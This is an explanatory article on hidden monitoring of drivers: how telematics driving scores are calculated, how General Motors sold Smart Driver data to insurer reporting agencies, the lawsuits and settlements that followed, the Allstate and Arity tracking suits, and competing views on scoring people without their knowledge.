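# Undisclosed AI monitoring of people and accountability for the harm it does

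## What hidden monitoring is and how a driving score is made

Monitoring is hidden, or undisclosed, when a person does not know that someone is collecting data about them, does not know what the data are used for, or does not know how the data affect them. Companies and public bodies do this with software that watches, scores and prices people, and two of the best-documented cases involve driving. Motor insurers set prices with *telematics*, the recording and transmission of data on how, when and where a vehicle travels, by the car itself, a plug-in device or a phone app. Lawmakers have also begun to require cars to monitor drivers for drowsiness and distraction. In both cases, software judges drivers from sensor readings, and the drivers may have little idea how.

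### Three forms of undisclosed monitoring

In *unknown collection*, people do not know that they are being recorded. Arity is a data company that the American insurer Allstate founded in 2016. In *Mahoney et al. v. Allstate et al* (2025), the plaintiffs, two users of GasBuddy, a phone app for finding cheap fuel, allege that Arity paid app makers to build its tracking code into GasBuddy and other apps. Such code, called a software development kit, runs inside another company's app and can send data to its own maker. One plaintiff, Michael Mahoney, had used GasBuddy in the car for years to compare prices and says he knew nothing of Arity. The plaintiffs also allege that Arity sought out apps that already used location so that nobody would find the tracking odd.

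In *unknown use*, the person knows about the recording but not its purpose. Life360, a family location-sharing app, asked users for location and motion data and told them it might share location with third parties for purposes such as research, tailored advertising and analytics. Fuel Rewards, a discount scheme for Shell customers, asked for location to find good fuel prices nearby. Drivers who sued Allstate and Arity say neither app told them their data would be used in insurance decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held in *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation* that they had pleaded a lack of consent well enough to proceed.

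These remain allegations, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true without testing them. The companies answered the surviving claims in April 2026 and the court had set no trial date, according to *Allstate Driving Data Privacy Litigation*, a page by Keller Rohrback, the law firm that filed the Mahoney complaint. Allstate replied, in KSL's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers*, that people who share data through Arity-powered apps do so after clear notice and an explicit opt-in.

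In *unknown effect*, the person knows about the recording and its purpose but cannot tell what it does to them. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a voluntary programme at a large American insurer between 2012 and 2016. New customers who joined plugged a small device into their car for up to six months. The insurer told them which habits counted (high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking) and the average and range of the discounts, but not how a given amount of harsh braking translated into a discount. This is the mildest of the three forms, since these customers had agreed to take part and received feedback as they drove, but the person still cannot check the result.

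Hidden monitoring differs from monitoring that people know about and dislike. Tesla, which also sells insurance, uses a driver's monthly "Safety Score" to help set the premium in most places where it offers driving-based cover, though not in California. According to The Drive's *Tesla Insurance Charges You More if You Drive at Night*, many customers complained about how much a little late-night driving raised their rates, and some shifted their morning commute by a few minutes to avoid the penalised hours. They could do so because Tesla publishes the hours. Jin and Vasserman put the average customer's dislike of monitoring at $93, which includes lost privacy, extra effort at the wheel and the bother of deciding. Customers who don't know they are monitored cannot weigh these drawbacks against a discount, refuse, or drive differently (which the monitored customers in that study did). They will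 not complain either, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that people accept the practice.

### What the sensors record

American insurers collect driving data through a plug-in device, the vehicle's own systems or a phone, according to slides from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2024). They ask each driver for consent when they use a phone, but ask the vehicle's owner when they use a plug-in device or the car's own systems. A relative who borrows the car may therefore generate data under the owner's consent rather than their own.

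A plug-in device records fairly little. Progressive, one of the largest American motor insurers, lists the readings for its commercial customers in its *Smart Haul® and Snapshot ProView® Privacy Statement*: speed, time of day, G-force, GPS location, the vehicle's identification number, and when someone plugs in or removes the device. From these readings, Progressive calculates trip length, miles driven, and rates of braking and acceleration.

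Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* that a phone measures driving less accurately than a "black box" installed in the car, but can detect the driver handling the phone, which a box cannot. The European insurer's app they examined reads the phone's GPS, accelerometer (which senses changes in speed) and gyroscope (which senses rotation), and logs phone use. The Mahoney plaintiffs say Arity's code collected position, altitude, heading and speed, and sent both raw readings and "derived events" such as speeding and distracted driving.

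Phone records of a trip do not show whether the phone's owner was driving. The drivers suing Allstate and Arity allege that the code recorded trips as driving even when the owner was a passenger in a bus, a taxi or a friend's car. The Mahoney plaintiffs say Arity tried to reduce this problem by buying names, phone numbers and addresses from the app makers, and driving data from carmakers including Toyota, Mazda and Jeep, to tie the phone records to particular people. If these allegations are right, a bus driver's braking could be recorded as a passenger's, and the error would carry through every later step.

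### How readings become events

Software next searches the stream of readings for events, often by applying a simple threshold. Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details*, which explains the company's monitoring programme for private motorists, defines a hard brake as a fall in speed of about seven miles per hour or more within one second, a deceleration of roughly a third of a g. It defines a "fast start" as a gain of about nine miles per hour within a second. Definitions differ a good deal between companies, as the European app and Tesla's *Safety Score* show.

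| Behaviour | Progressive | App studied by Cevolini and colleagues | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Speed falls by about 7 mph per second or more | Counted with other risky manoeuvres, per kilometre | A factor of its own |
| Speeding | Not on the list | Share of time over the limit, and by how much | Over 85 mph, or far faster than nearby traffic |
| Night driving | Midnight to 4 a.m., weekends only | Time at night, alongside rush hours and urban roads | 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. |
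| Phone use | Time spent holding the phone (app users only) | Phone unlocks per kilometre | Not on the list |

A nurse who drives home at one o'clock on a Wednesday morning loses points with Tesla but not with Progressive. A habitual speeder who brakes gently could do well with Progressive. Companies also change their scoring rules. Tesla's late-night window started at 10 p.m. when The Drive reported on it, and now starts at 11 p.m.

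Counting events can also mislead. Lee, Badescu and Lin (2026), in *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment*, used public recordings of volunteers driving set routes in Spain normally, aggressively and as if drowsy, with acceleration logged ten times a second. They pooled the readings from one driver's three motorway trips and marked the most extreme half a per cent of decelerations. The normal trip had 41 such readings and the drowsy trip 31, so a simple count made the drowsy trip look safer. But ten of the drowsy readings were among the most extreme tenth of a per cent, and none of the normal ones were. A sleepy driver may do very little for long stretches and then brake violently. This example covers one driver on one road, so it shows that counting readings past a single threshold can be misleading, but not how often that happens.

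### From sub-scores to a driving score

A *driving score* is a number computed from such data and meant to predict accident risk. The app that Cevolini and colleagues studied gives every trip four sub-scores, each running from 0 (poor) to 100 (excellent):

- *Attentive driving* falls as the driver unlocks the phone more often per kilometre.
- *Conscious driving* falls with the share of time spent above the speed limit and with the size of the excess.
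- *Smooth driving* falls with the number of risky manoeuvres per kilometre, among them harsh braking, sharp cornering and U-turns.
- *Contextual* falls with time spent driving at night, in rush hours or on urban roads.

The trip score is a weighted average of the four:

trip score = (w₁ × attentive) + (w₂ × conscious) + (w₃ × smooth) + (w₄ × contextual), where the weights add up to 1.

The insurer picks the weights, and an example with invented sub-scores and weights shows how much they matter. Trip 1 is a late drive across a city by someone who never touches their phone. Trip 2 is a midday drive on an open road by someone who keeps unlocking their phone. Insurer A gives attention the most weight, using 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the order of the formula. Insurer B gives circumstances the most weight, using 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

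| | Attentive | Conscious | Smooth | Contextual | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 (night, city, phone untouched) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 77 | 58 |
| Trip 2 (midday, open road, phone in use) | 30 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 59 | 76 |

For trip 1, insurer A's sum is 36 + 24 + 14 + 3 = 77 and insurer B's is 9 + 16 + 21 + 12 = 58, though the driving is the same. The two insurers also rank the trips in opposite order. A gap of 19 points is large compared with the spread in the real data, where half of all weekly scores fell between 43 and 77. Trip 1 would be at the edge of the top quarter with A and below the middle with B.

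Insurer B's heavy contextual weight may predict claims better if night driving in cities leads to more of them. But it also means that a cleaner on a late shift pays more because of her hours, however well she drives. Drivers could work out the weights from a handful of trips with school algebra, but only if they can see the sub-scores as well as the total.

Tesla calculates its score differently. It first estimates collisions per million miles by multiplying 0.328 by a penalty for each risky habit. Each penalty is a fixed number, about 1.259 for hard braking, raised to the power of the driver's measured value for that habit. The score is 118.83 minus 57.44 times the estimate. A driver with no penalties scores 100. A hard-braking value of 1, with no other penalties, raises the estimate to 0.413 and lowers the score to about 95. A value of 2 lowers it to about 89.

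Tesla has changed the weights in its Safety Score. In the formula given in its *Previous Safety Score Versions*, each unit of "forced disengagement", when the car shuts off its driver-assistance system because the driver ignores warnings, raised predicted collisions by 32 per cent. In the current formula it raises them by 18 per cent, while the penalty for hard braking is slightly higher. Tesla attributes the new weights to having more data, 26.5 billion miles instead of 22 billion. The score on the app's main screen also now counts every mile driven with FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software, as a 100, so someone who scores 80 by hand and uses the software for half their miles sees a 90. Tesla sells that software, so it has a commercial interest in this rule as well as a statistical one.

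### From the score to the premium

According to Jin and Vasserman, American insurers usually set a premium by multiplying a base rate by factors for the driver, the vehicle, the location, the "tier" (past claims, traffic violations and credit records) and the level of cover, then adding an amount for overheads and profit. The driving score is one more adjustment, usually made at renewal. In the programme they studied, monitored drivers received an average renewal discount of about 7 per cent, or some $44 on the average six-month premium of $632. Individual adjustments ranged from surcharges to much larger discounts. Jin and Vasserman withhold the exact limits to avoid identifying the insurer, but they give a 15 per cent surcharge and a 40 per cent discount as an example, which would put the same policy anywhere between about $379 and $727.

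Progressive applies its results at renewal too, as a discount or an increase, and a customer who leaves the programme after 45 days without supplying enough data pays a surcharge. It also calculates a result at the start for new customers who bring a full set of driving data from a source it approves. The Mahoney plaintiffs quote marketing in which Arity offered insurers driving behaviour data to use when quoting a price for "nearly any driver". A person could then be charged more because of a score by an insurer whose device or app they had never used.

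State regulators see some of this because insurers must file their pricing rules, but Jin and Vasserman warn that the filings on monitoring programmes are hard to interpret reliably.

### Where machine learning comes in

Much of the process of making a driving score needs no machine learning. Progressive defines a hard brake by a threshold, and the European trip score is a weighted average. Tesla used statistical modelling to choose its numbers, but applying them takes only arithmetic.

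Learning methods matter more in the step from driving data to expected claims. Some insurers skip the score and feed data such as mileage or hard braking straight into their pricing models, according to the NCSL slides. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) tested XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost predicted both the chance of a claim and its cost better than neural networks or the linear models that insurers have traditionally used. On 15,000 test cases, its F1 score, which balances missed claims against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75. The drivers were synthetic, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the method would predict real accidents.

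A model of that kind is much harder to explain to a customer than an average of four numbers. But even a simple formula is opaque if the insurer keeps it private, which is why the drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study could not work out the discount rule.

### From mileage to driving style

*Usage-based insurance* is motor insurance whose price depends partly on recorded driving. The first such policies, the pay-as-you-drive policies of the early 2000s, used distance, on the idea that people who drive less have fewer accidents. Critics pointed out that people who drive more also gain experience, and insurers moved to pay-how-you-drive policies, which add braking, speed, steering and time of day. Cevolini and colleagues give the usual argument for the change, which is that using a phone at the wheel causes accidents, while age and gender only correlate with them.

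By 2012 Progressive had been gathering driving data for 15 years. That year it announced that driving behaviour had more than twice the predictive power of any other rating factor, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Key driving behaviours better indicators of risk than traditional rating variables* (2012). The claim came from a company press release, but Jin and Vasserman's findings are consistent with it. Drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average made 29 per cent more claims in the period after monitoring ended. Progressive offered only discounts at first, but in March 2015 it began raising prices for some of the riskier drivers it monitored, according to Insurance Journal's *Progressive to Risk Raising Rates on Risky Snapshot Drivers* (2015). By 2017 insurers with over 60 per cent of the American market offered some form of monitoring.

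### Consumer reporting agencies

Companies that collect driving data sometimes pass it to others. A *data broker* gathers data on people from other sources and sells it or scores made from it. Under American law, a broker becomes a *consumer reporting agency* when it supplies reports on individuals for decisions such as insurance or credit, and it must then let those people see their information and have errors corrected. An insurer that charges someone more because of such a report must send them an *adverse action notice*. General Motors passed data from its Smart Driver feature to consumer reporting agencies. The Mahoney plaintiffs describe one Arity company as a registered data broker in California and a sister company as a consumer reporting agency. Being a consumer reporting agency can also protect a company from some legal claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can’t delete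 class action over alleged secret app tracking*, the judge dismissed some of the claims against Arity because federal credit-reporting law overrode them.

### Driver monitoring systems

A *driver monitoring system* watches the driver, usually through a cabin camera. Toyota introduced an early one in 2006 that used a camera on the steering column and infrared light to follow the driver's face. If the driver looked away while the car detected a hazard ahead, the car gave a warning and then braked briefly. By 2008 Toyota's system could also monitor the eyelids for signs of sleep. Such a system needs no score and no connection to an insurer, since its warnings are useful only in the moment. EU law requires distraction and drowsiness warnings to work in a *closed loop*, with the data staying inside the system, but drivers have no easy way to tell whether the car has kept the recording.

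## How General Motors drivers were scored without knowing it

The best-documented case of hidden driver scoring concerns Smart Driver, a feature that General Motors (GM) offered until 2024 in its Chevrolet, GMC, Cadillac and Buick cars. GM presented it as a way for people to improve their driving, but also sold the data to two companies that compile reports for insurers. Some drivers learned of the sales only after an insurer turned them down or raised their premium. Some had known about Smart Driver but not about the sales, while others did not know they had signed up.

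Much of what the public knows comes from government lawsuits, above all the *Complaint* against GM by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The FTC announced it in January 2025 and formally issued it a year later. It gives one side's account, and GM has neither admitted nor denied the allegations. But the FTC quotes GM's sign-up screens, privacy statements and instructions to dealers, so those parts are better supported than its account of what drivers understood or would have done.

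### What GM told drivers

Smart Driver was part of OnStar, the service that links GM cars to the company over a mobile network. OnStar began in 1996 as a way to reach an operator who could send help in an emergency, and GM later added navigation and other features. From the 2015 model year GM fitted some cars with 4G connections, and an executive told investors that year how much more data the company could now get from a car.

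Smart Driver users earned badges, kept up "streaks" and saw feedback on their trips. GM told them that OnStar might record their location, the time of day and their speed during events such as hard braking, "in order to provide you with your driving activity information". It added that Smart Driver was not meant to assess whether they obeyed driving laws. GM did not mention insurers in either statement.

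In its May 2018 privacy statement, GM told customers that it might share data with a third party, such as a usage-based insurer, if they had chosen that company's service or authorised it to request data. This is GM's best evidence of disclosure. The FTC answers that a reader would take the statement to mean that GM would ask permission first.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), GM stated in its California privacy notice that it did not sell data on drivers' behaviour or location. California law lets people opt out of such sales, and GM offered a way to do so, but opting out did not affect the data going to the two companies that supplied insurers.

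### How enrolment worked

Dealers signed customers up for OnStar while they were still at the dealership. The FTC describes three screens:

1. On the first, the customer accepted or declined the OnStar terms and GM's privacy statement. Anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that this would switch off "all services", including automatic crash response.
2. On the second, the customer accepted or declined Smart Driver together with notifications about the car, such as low tyre pressure, a due oil change or a theft alarm. One pair of buttons covered both.
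3. The third screen summarised the customer's choices. It listed the notifications but left out Smart Driver.

Customers could get a warning about a soft tyre only by joining a programme that recorded their driving, and a printout of the summary would not have shown that they had joined. GM also gave dealers a script that listed Smart Driver among notifications "to help you maintain and monitor your vehicle's health", although Smart Driver was unrelated to the vehicle's health.

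The FTC's evidence that people missed the feature is anecdotal. The FTC cites a New York Times reporter who did not recall seeing the second screen when she and her husband enrolled, and a customer who told GM, "I didn't even know that existed." Nobody knows how many people enrolled without realizing it. There is better evidence that the enrollment screens left customers uninformed about the data sales, because the Smart Driver screen did not say that GM passed the data to consumer reporting agencies.

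### What the cars recorded

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it announced the case, said in a statement published by the FTC that GM had monitored and sold data on location and driving behaviour "sometimes as often as every three seconds". According to the complaint, insurers did not receive readings that often, because GM ran two separate collection programs in its cars and the data in the insurance reports came from the slower one.

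| | Location stream ("Task A") | Smart Driver events ("Task B") |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | About nine million at its peak | Cars whose owners had enrolled in Smart Driver |
| Timing | Every three seconds from ignition | When a driving event occurred |
| Buyers | Wejo, later Jacobs, and companies they licensed | Verisk, LexisNexis, Wejo and Jacobs |
| Main uses | Transport planning, advertising analysis, choosing shop sites | Reports on individual drivers for insurers |

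The location stream contained a reading every three seconds, or 1,200 for each hour of driving. Each reading gave the time and the car's speed, heading, elevation, and latitude and longitude to six decimal places, a precision of about 11 centimetres. Satellite positioning in a car is rarely that accurate, but the data were good enough to follow one car as it circled a hospital's parking garage.

GM licensed this stream from 2018 to Wejo, a British connected-car data company. Jacobs, an American consulting firm, took over when it bought Wejo's assets out of bankruptcy in January 2024. Both companies could license the data to others with GM's approval, and for a time the data included the radio station the driver was listening to. GM's internal privacy assessments listed "data monetization" as the stream's main purpose. The car industry knew that such data were sensitive. In a 2020 court filing,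 a trade group to which GM belongs cited research that four random points in time and space identify a person with 95 per cent accuracy.

The Smart Driver program recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and whether the driver wore a seat belt. It stored each event with the time, the place, a trip number and the vehicle identification number (VIN), then sent the data to GM when the driver switched off the engine. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a separate suit against GM, lists 36 kinds of recorded data, including the odometer reading.

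### From GM to the insurers

Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions are both consumer reporting agencies. According to the FTC, GM agreed to supply data to Verisk in December 2016 and to LexisNexis in August 2019. California's attorney general says the sales began in 2020.

Verisk and LexisNexis both received names, addresses, VINs and records of hard braking, hard acceleration and speeds above 80 mph. Verisk also got mileage, while LexisNexis got email addresses, seat-belt use and the times when the engine started and stopped. Verisk's contract barred GM from including precise location, but LexisNexis's did not, so LexisNexis received the location of each event, including where the driver parked. According to the California complaint, LexisNexis did not use location in its driver ratings, even in states that allow insurers to rate people on driving. If so, drivers lost privacy over where they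 parked without any improvement in the ratings. When investigators asked GM why it sent location to one company and not the other, GM replied that the contracts required it.

The two companies used the VIN to match events to a person and typically compiled six months of events into a report. LexisNexis listed the date and time of each one. The two companies also developed a driver-rating product that insurers could buy. A VIN identifies a car, so a report on one person could include a spouse's or a teenager's driving. An insurer pricing a policy for the whole household might want that, but the report would still be wrong about the person it named.

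The FTC's complaint contains no formula for the ratings, and drivers had no published rules like those available to Tesla's customers. The event records also lack context, so a driver who brakes hard because a child runs into the road produces the same record as one who does so because he was following too closely.

GM made about $20 million nationwide from its sales to the two companies, according to the California complaint. The states that later settled with GM said it sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. If the two figures cover roughly the same people, GM earned a little under $2 per driver. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Applauds FTC Settlement with GM Over Tracking Driver Locations* (2025) describes carmakers as having sold data "for pennies a driver". A driver could lose much more, since a 10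 per cent rise on the average six-month premium of $632 in Jin and Vasserman's study is $63, more than thirty times what GM earned per driver.

### How drivers found out

Many drivers learned of the reports from adverse action notices sent by their insurers, according to the FTC. Some GM owners then checked their LexisNexis files and found hundreds of records of their own driving. One told GM's customer service, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

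The case became public on 11 March 2024, when the New York Times reported that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers. One driver in the article, Kenn Dahl, owned a software company near Seattle and leased a Chevrolet Bolt. His car insurance had gone up by 21 per cent in 2022, and other insurers' quotes were high too. An insurance agent told him that his LexisNexis report was a factor, so he asked for a copy. It was 258 pages long and listed 640 trips that he or his wife had made in the Bolt over six months, with the start and end times, distance, and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration for each.

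Volvoikar (2026), on the consumer technology site Techlicious, reports a steeper rise of 80 per cent for another driver, Temeika Clay, after GM shared 603 records of her driving. Neither case shows how much of the rise came from the driving data. Car insurance prices were rising quickly across the United States in those years, and insurers consider many factors at renewal. Dahl's agent said the report was one factor but did not say how much it contributed.

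GM stopped sending data to LexisNexis and Verisk on 20 March 2024, nine days after the article appeared. The FTC alleges that Jacobs kept receiving Smart Driver data until 5 April, which GM did not mention in its press release on ending the programme. GM removed the feature from its apps on 26 June.

In late 2023, before the newspaper questioned GM, California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, asked the company to describe how it used and disclosed driving and location data. According to the California complaint, GM mentioned recipients such as emergency responders but left out LexisNexis and Verisk, although it had been selling data to both for three years. If that is right, the agency's inquiry missed something a customer could find by requesting a file, provided the customer knew which company to ask.

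### The settlements

GM has settled with the FTC, with California, and with a coalition of 35 other states and the District of Columbia.

| | FTC | California | 35 states and the District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced January 2025, final January 2026 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Payment | None | $12.75 million | $220 million |
| Sharing driving data with consumer reporting agencies | Banned for five years, even with consent | Banned for five years unless the driver consents | Only with the driver's express consent |

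The FTC issued its final order on 13 January 2026 and announced it the next day, according to the car site CarPro. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars GM from disclosing driving data to any consumer reporting agency for five years, until January 2031. For the order's full 20 years, it also requires GM to get a driver's "affirmative express consent" before collecting, using or sharing the data.

Under the FTC's definition of that consent, GM must first tell the driver what it will collect, why, who will receive it and how to withdraw, and it must do so outside any privacy policy or terms of service. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, which rules out the single pair of buttons on the old second screen. GM may not make a service worse for drivers who refuse, unless the service needs the data to work. Exceptions include emergencies, legal requests, safety investigations and product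 research.

The order also gave GM 180 days, until about mid-July 2026, to delete the data it already held, unless the driver consented to its being kept or a listed exception applied. GM must also ask earlier buyers to delete their copies, and may not share data with a buyer again until that buyer confirms receiving the request. A buyer could confirm receipt and still keep the data, since the order does not bind buyers. GM's first sworn compliance report is due in January 2027.

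The American Property Casualty Insurance Association opposed the five-year ban, arguing that it would harm consumers, limit competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers. The Consumer Data Industry Association added that it would deprive drivers of their rights under federal credit-reporting law, such as access to their files. The FTC (2026) called the ban appropriate because GM had misled people, and pointed out that GM owners could still send their data directly to insurers through an app or plug-in device. That addresses the concern about usage-based discounts better than the one about rights, because drivers may have a weaker claim to see data that an insurer gathers for itself. Another commenter asked for outside audits with public results, but the FTC adopted the order unchanged.

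California settled with GM on 8 May 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), the settlement was the largest penalty so far under the state's privacy law and the state's first case on *data minimisation*, the rule that a company may collect, keep and share only the data it reasonably needs for its stated purpose. The state alleged that GM kept driving data for years after OnStar needed it, and then sold it for a purpose drivers had never heard of. GM's written privacy policies required a risk assessment before such a sale, but the company could not find one covering LexisNexis and Verisk.

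California also bans sales to consumer reporting agencies for five years, but the Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) contains an exception for drivers who consent. The FTC's ban has no such exception, so it is the stricter rule for now. GM must send California officials an annual report on its privacy assessments for four years.

The coalition led by Oregon and Washington announced the largest settlement, for $220 million, on 29 October 2026. GM must limit the driving data it collects and get express consent before collecting or sharing it, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). California's penalty brings the total to $232.75 million, according to Walford's *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data* (2026). That is more than eleven times the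 $20 million GM reportedly earned from LexisNexis and Verisk, a figure that excludes income from the data GM licensed to Wejo and Jacobs.

Drivers had brought class actions against GM, OnStar, LexisNexis and Verisk by May 2024, The Columbian reported. Arkansas and Texas were still suing GM in May 2026, according to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*.

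### What GM admitted and what courts found

In *GM reaches settlement agreement with FTC on Smart Driver* (2025), General Motors wrote that it had ended Smart Driver, unenrolled every customer and closed its "third-party telematics relationships with LexisNexis and Verisk". It said it had created the program to promote safer driving and ended it because of customer feedback. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that GM described its commitments to the FTC as going "above and beyond existing law". After the October 2026 settlement, a spokesperson told Reuters that GM was committed to being clear about what data it uses and what choices customers have.

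GM has not admitted that it misled anyone. In the FTC case it accepted only the facts needed to give the agency jurisdiction. The FTC recorded that it had "reason to believe" GM had broken the law, which is the standard for issuing a complaint, not a finding made after a hearing. The Napa court entered its judgment without taking evidence or deciding any question of fact or law. No judge or jury in these settled cases has therefore ruled on the central claims that the sign-up process deceived drivers and that the data raised their premiums.

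The two claims are not equally well supported. The first rests largely on the wording of screens, scripts and privacy notices, which readers can judge without a trial. The second depends on what insurers did with the reports, and neither the FTC nor California has published a count.

### The Texas suit against Allstate and Arity

On 13 January 2025, three days before the FTC announced its case against GM, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity. According to the law firm Hunton, it was the first suit to enforce a state's comprehensive data privacy law. Like the Mahoney plaintiffs, Texas alleges that Arity paid the makers of GasBuddy and other apps to carry its tracking code, which FKKS's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate* calls the Arity Driving Engine. Texas says the tracking covered more than 45 million people and trillions of miles,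 according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025).

Arity's alleged collection was harder to notice than GM's. A GM owner had bought the car from a GM dealer, held an OnStar account and had at least seen a "Smart Driver" screen. A GasBuddy user had no obvious reason to suspect an insurer was involved. Phone records can also make a passenger look like the driver, whereas a VIN at least identifies the vehicle. GM sold data to outside agencies that supplied insurers, while Arity belongs to an insurer, Allstate. Texas alleges that Allstate used the data in its own underwriting and also sold it to competitors.

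The Texas courts have not ruled on these allegations. On 10 April 2025 Judge Vince Santini ruled in a one-page order that the state could not sue Allstate Corporation in Texas, because the company is neither headquartered nor incorporated there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). He ruled the same way on Arity 875, the Arity company that developed the code, and Texas appealed that ruling. When the state's Fifteenth Court of Appeals heard argument on 21 May 2026, the justices seemed divided, and Chief Justice Scott Brister suggested that Texas courts did have jurisdiction over Arity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. In the private suit in Illinois, where Allstate has its headquarters, a judge has let some of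 the claims proceed.

### How many premiums changed

Claims Journal reports that insurers used GM's data to set premiums and sometimes to raise them. The FTC alleges that some drivers paid more and others lost coverage. Neither gives the number of drivers affected. The states' settlement covers 10.3 million drivers whose data GM sold, a much larger group than those whose insurers looked at a report.

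The known cases also lean towards bad outcomes. A driver gets an adverse action notice only if a report counts against them, so someone whose smooth driving earned a lower quote would have had no notice and no reason to complain to GM. Insurers maintain that telematics rewards good drivers with lower premiums, and some GM owners may have benefited without knowing it. Jin and Vasserman found an average discount, but the drivers in their study had volunteered, so the finding may not apply to GM owners.

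California is the only state where it is clear whether the data sales raised drivers' premiums. State investigators found that insurers had ordered no reports on California drivers, probably because state law forbids insurers to use driving data to set premiums. GM sold Californians' data with no more warning than it gave other drivers, but the sales did not raise their premiums. The ban protected them where notices and opt-outs had failed, though it did not protect the privacy of people whose parking locations had gone to LexisNexis.

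If investigators could establish that insurers had ordered no reports on Californians, they could presumably also count the reports that insurers ordered on drivers in other states. Insurers' records would then show whether each of those drivers' premiums rose, fell or stayed the same at renewal.

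## Four views on monitoring people without their knowledge

People who agree that GM misled its customers still disagree about why it mattered. The *benefit view* is that scoring drivers makes prices fairer and roads safer, and GM's mistake was to hide a useful product. The *consent view* is that GM's only offence was hiding the scoring. The *limits view* is that drivers could not have bargained with GM or their insurers even with full information, so the law should bar some uses of the data. The *inspection view* is that no single driver could have seen how the data affected prices across the country, so someone with access to the records has to check.

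All four views came up in California in 2026, in an argument over a bill, AB 311, that would have let motor insurers use telematics to set prices for drivers who opted in. California is the only state that does not allow this, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data*. Its Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, makes insurers rely mainly on a driver's safety record, mileage and experience. Two Senate committees passed the bill before a third shelved it in August, Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* reported. Drivers would have known that their driving was being recorded and why, but insurers could have kept their scoring models from the public. The bill would therefore have allowed the mildest form of undisclosed monitoring, in which people cannot tell how the data affect them.

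### Monitoring as a benefit

Without driving data, an insurer has to judge customers by the groups they belong to. Arity's *Auto insurance telematics explained* calls the usual measures, such as age, gender, marital status and credit score, "helpful, but indirect". A careful 19-year-old pays for the crashes of other 19-year-olds. An insurer that can see how he drives can charge him for his own risk, and he can lower his price by driving better, though he can't change his age. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an association of consumer groups critical of the industry, wrote that telematics could in theory assess risk much more fairly than prices that penalise people for their job title or credit score. It also thinks insurers exaggerate the savings.

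The underlying principle is that people should pay for the losses they are likely to cause. Robert Hartwig, an insurance economist, says in United Policyholders' *Insurers say data shows low credit scores predict risky driver behaviors* (2024) that premiums closer to people's actual losses are "unequivocally fair to everybody". But Hartwig was defending credit scores, which driving data are supposed to improve on. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association's *Proven relationship between credit-based insurance scores, actual driving behaviors, and insurance costs* (2020) also defended credit-based pricing, using billions of miles of driving data from telematics volunteers. It reports R² values above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Fits that close usually come from plotting averages of large groups, so they are weak evidence about any one careful driver with poor credit. If insurers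 add driving scores but keep credit scores, that driver will still pay more for having poor credit.

Ben-Shahar (2023), a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the safety argument for tracking. He credits tracking devices with saving thousands of lives and preventing millions of injuries, and asks why people still resist them. He traces this resistance to ideas about a dignified life, unequal power and fair distribution, which he treats as real values that compete with the safety gain. On his argument, people who object to tracking for these reasons still face the hard question of how many deaths their objection is worth.

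Road-safety campaigners in California made the same point from experience. Kellie Montalvo told senators that a texting driver killed her son Benjamin in 2020 while he was cycling. She said the driver had previous speeding tickets and crashes. California's existing rules would have marked such a driver as a poor risk without any telematics, so the argument for AB 311 in this case is that a reward for leaving the phone alone might have changed what the driver did that night. Damian Kevitt, who lost a leg when a car hit him and who founded the group Streets Are For Everyone, told Capitol Weekly that under the bill "you're literally getting paid to drive safer". Both studies he cited to senators had insurance-industry backing.

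Public bodies, which have no stake in premiums, also hold the benefit view. Since 7 July 2026, all newly registered cars and vans in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) lists it among "life-saving systems" that should help bring road deaths close to zero by 2050.

Few holders of this view defend secrecy. A week after the New York Times exposed the sale of carmakers' data, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association's *Insurers Highlight Safety Benefits of Telematics* (2024) stressed that in most programmes the driver is "fully aware", having installed the device or app and agreed to take part. The association also called for car owners to control who gets their cars' data. Its position fits the safety argument, because drivers who don't know they are being scored have no reason to drive more safely to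 improve their score. The pricing argument doesn't depend on drivers knowing, since an insurer can rank them by risk either way. The benefit view therefore supports hidden monitoring much less than open monitoring, and only on grounds of pricing.

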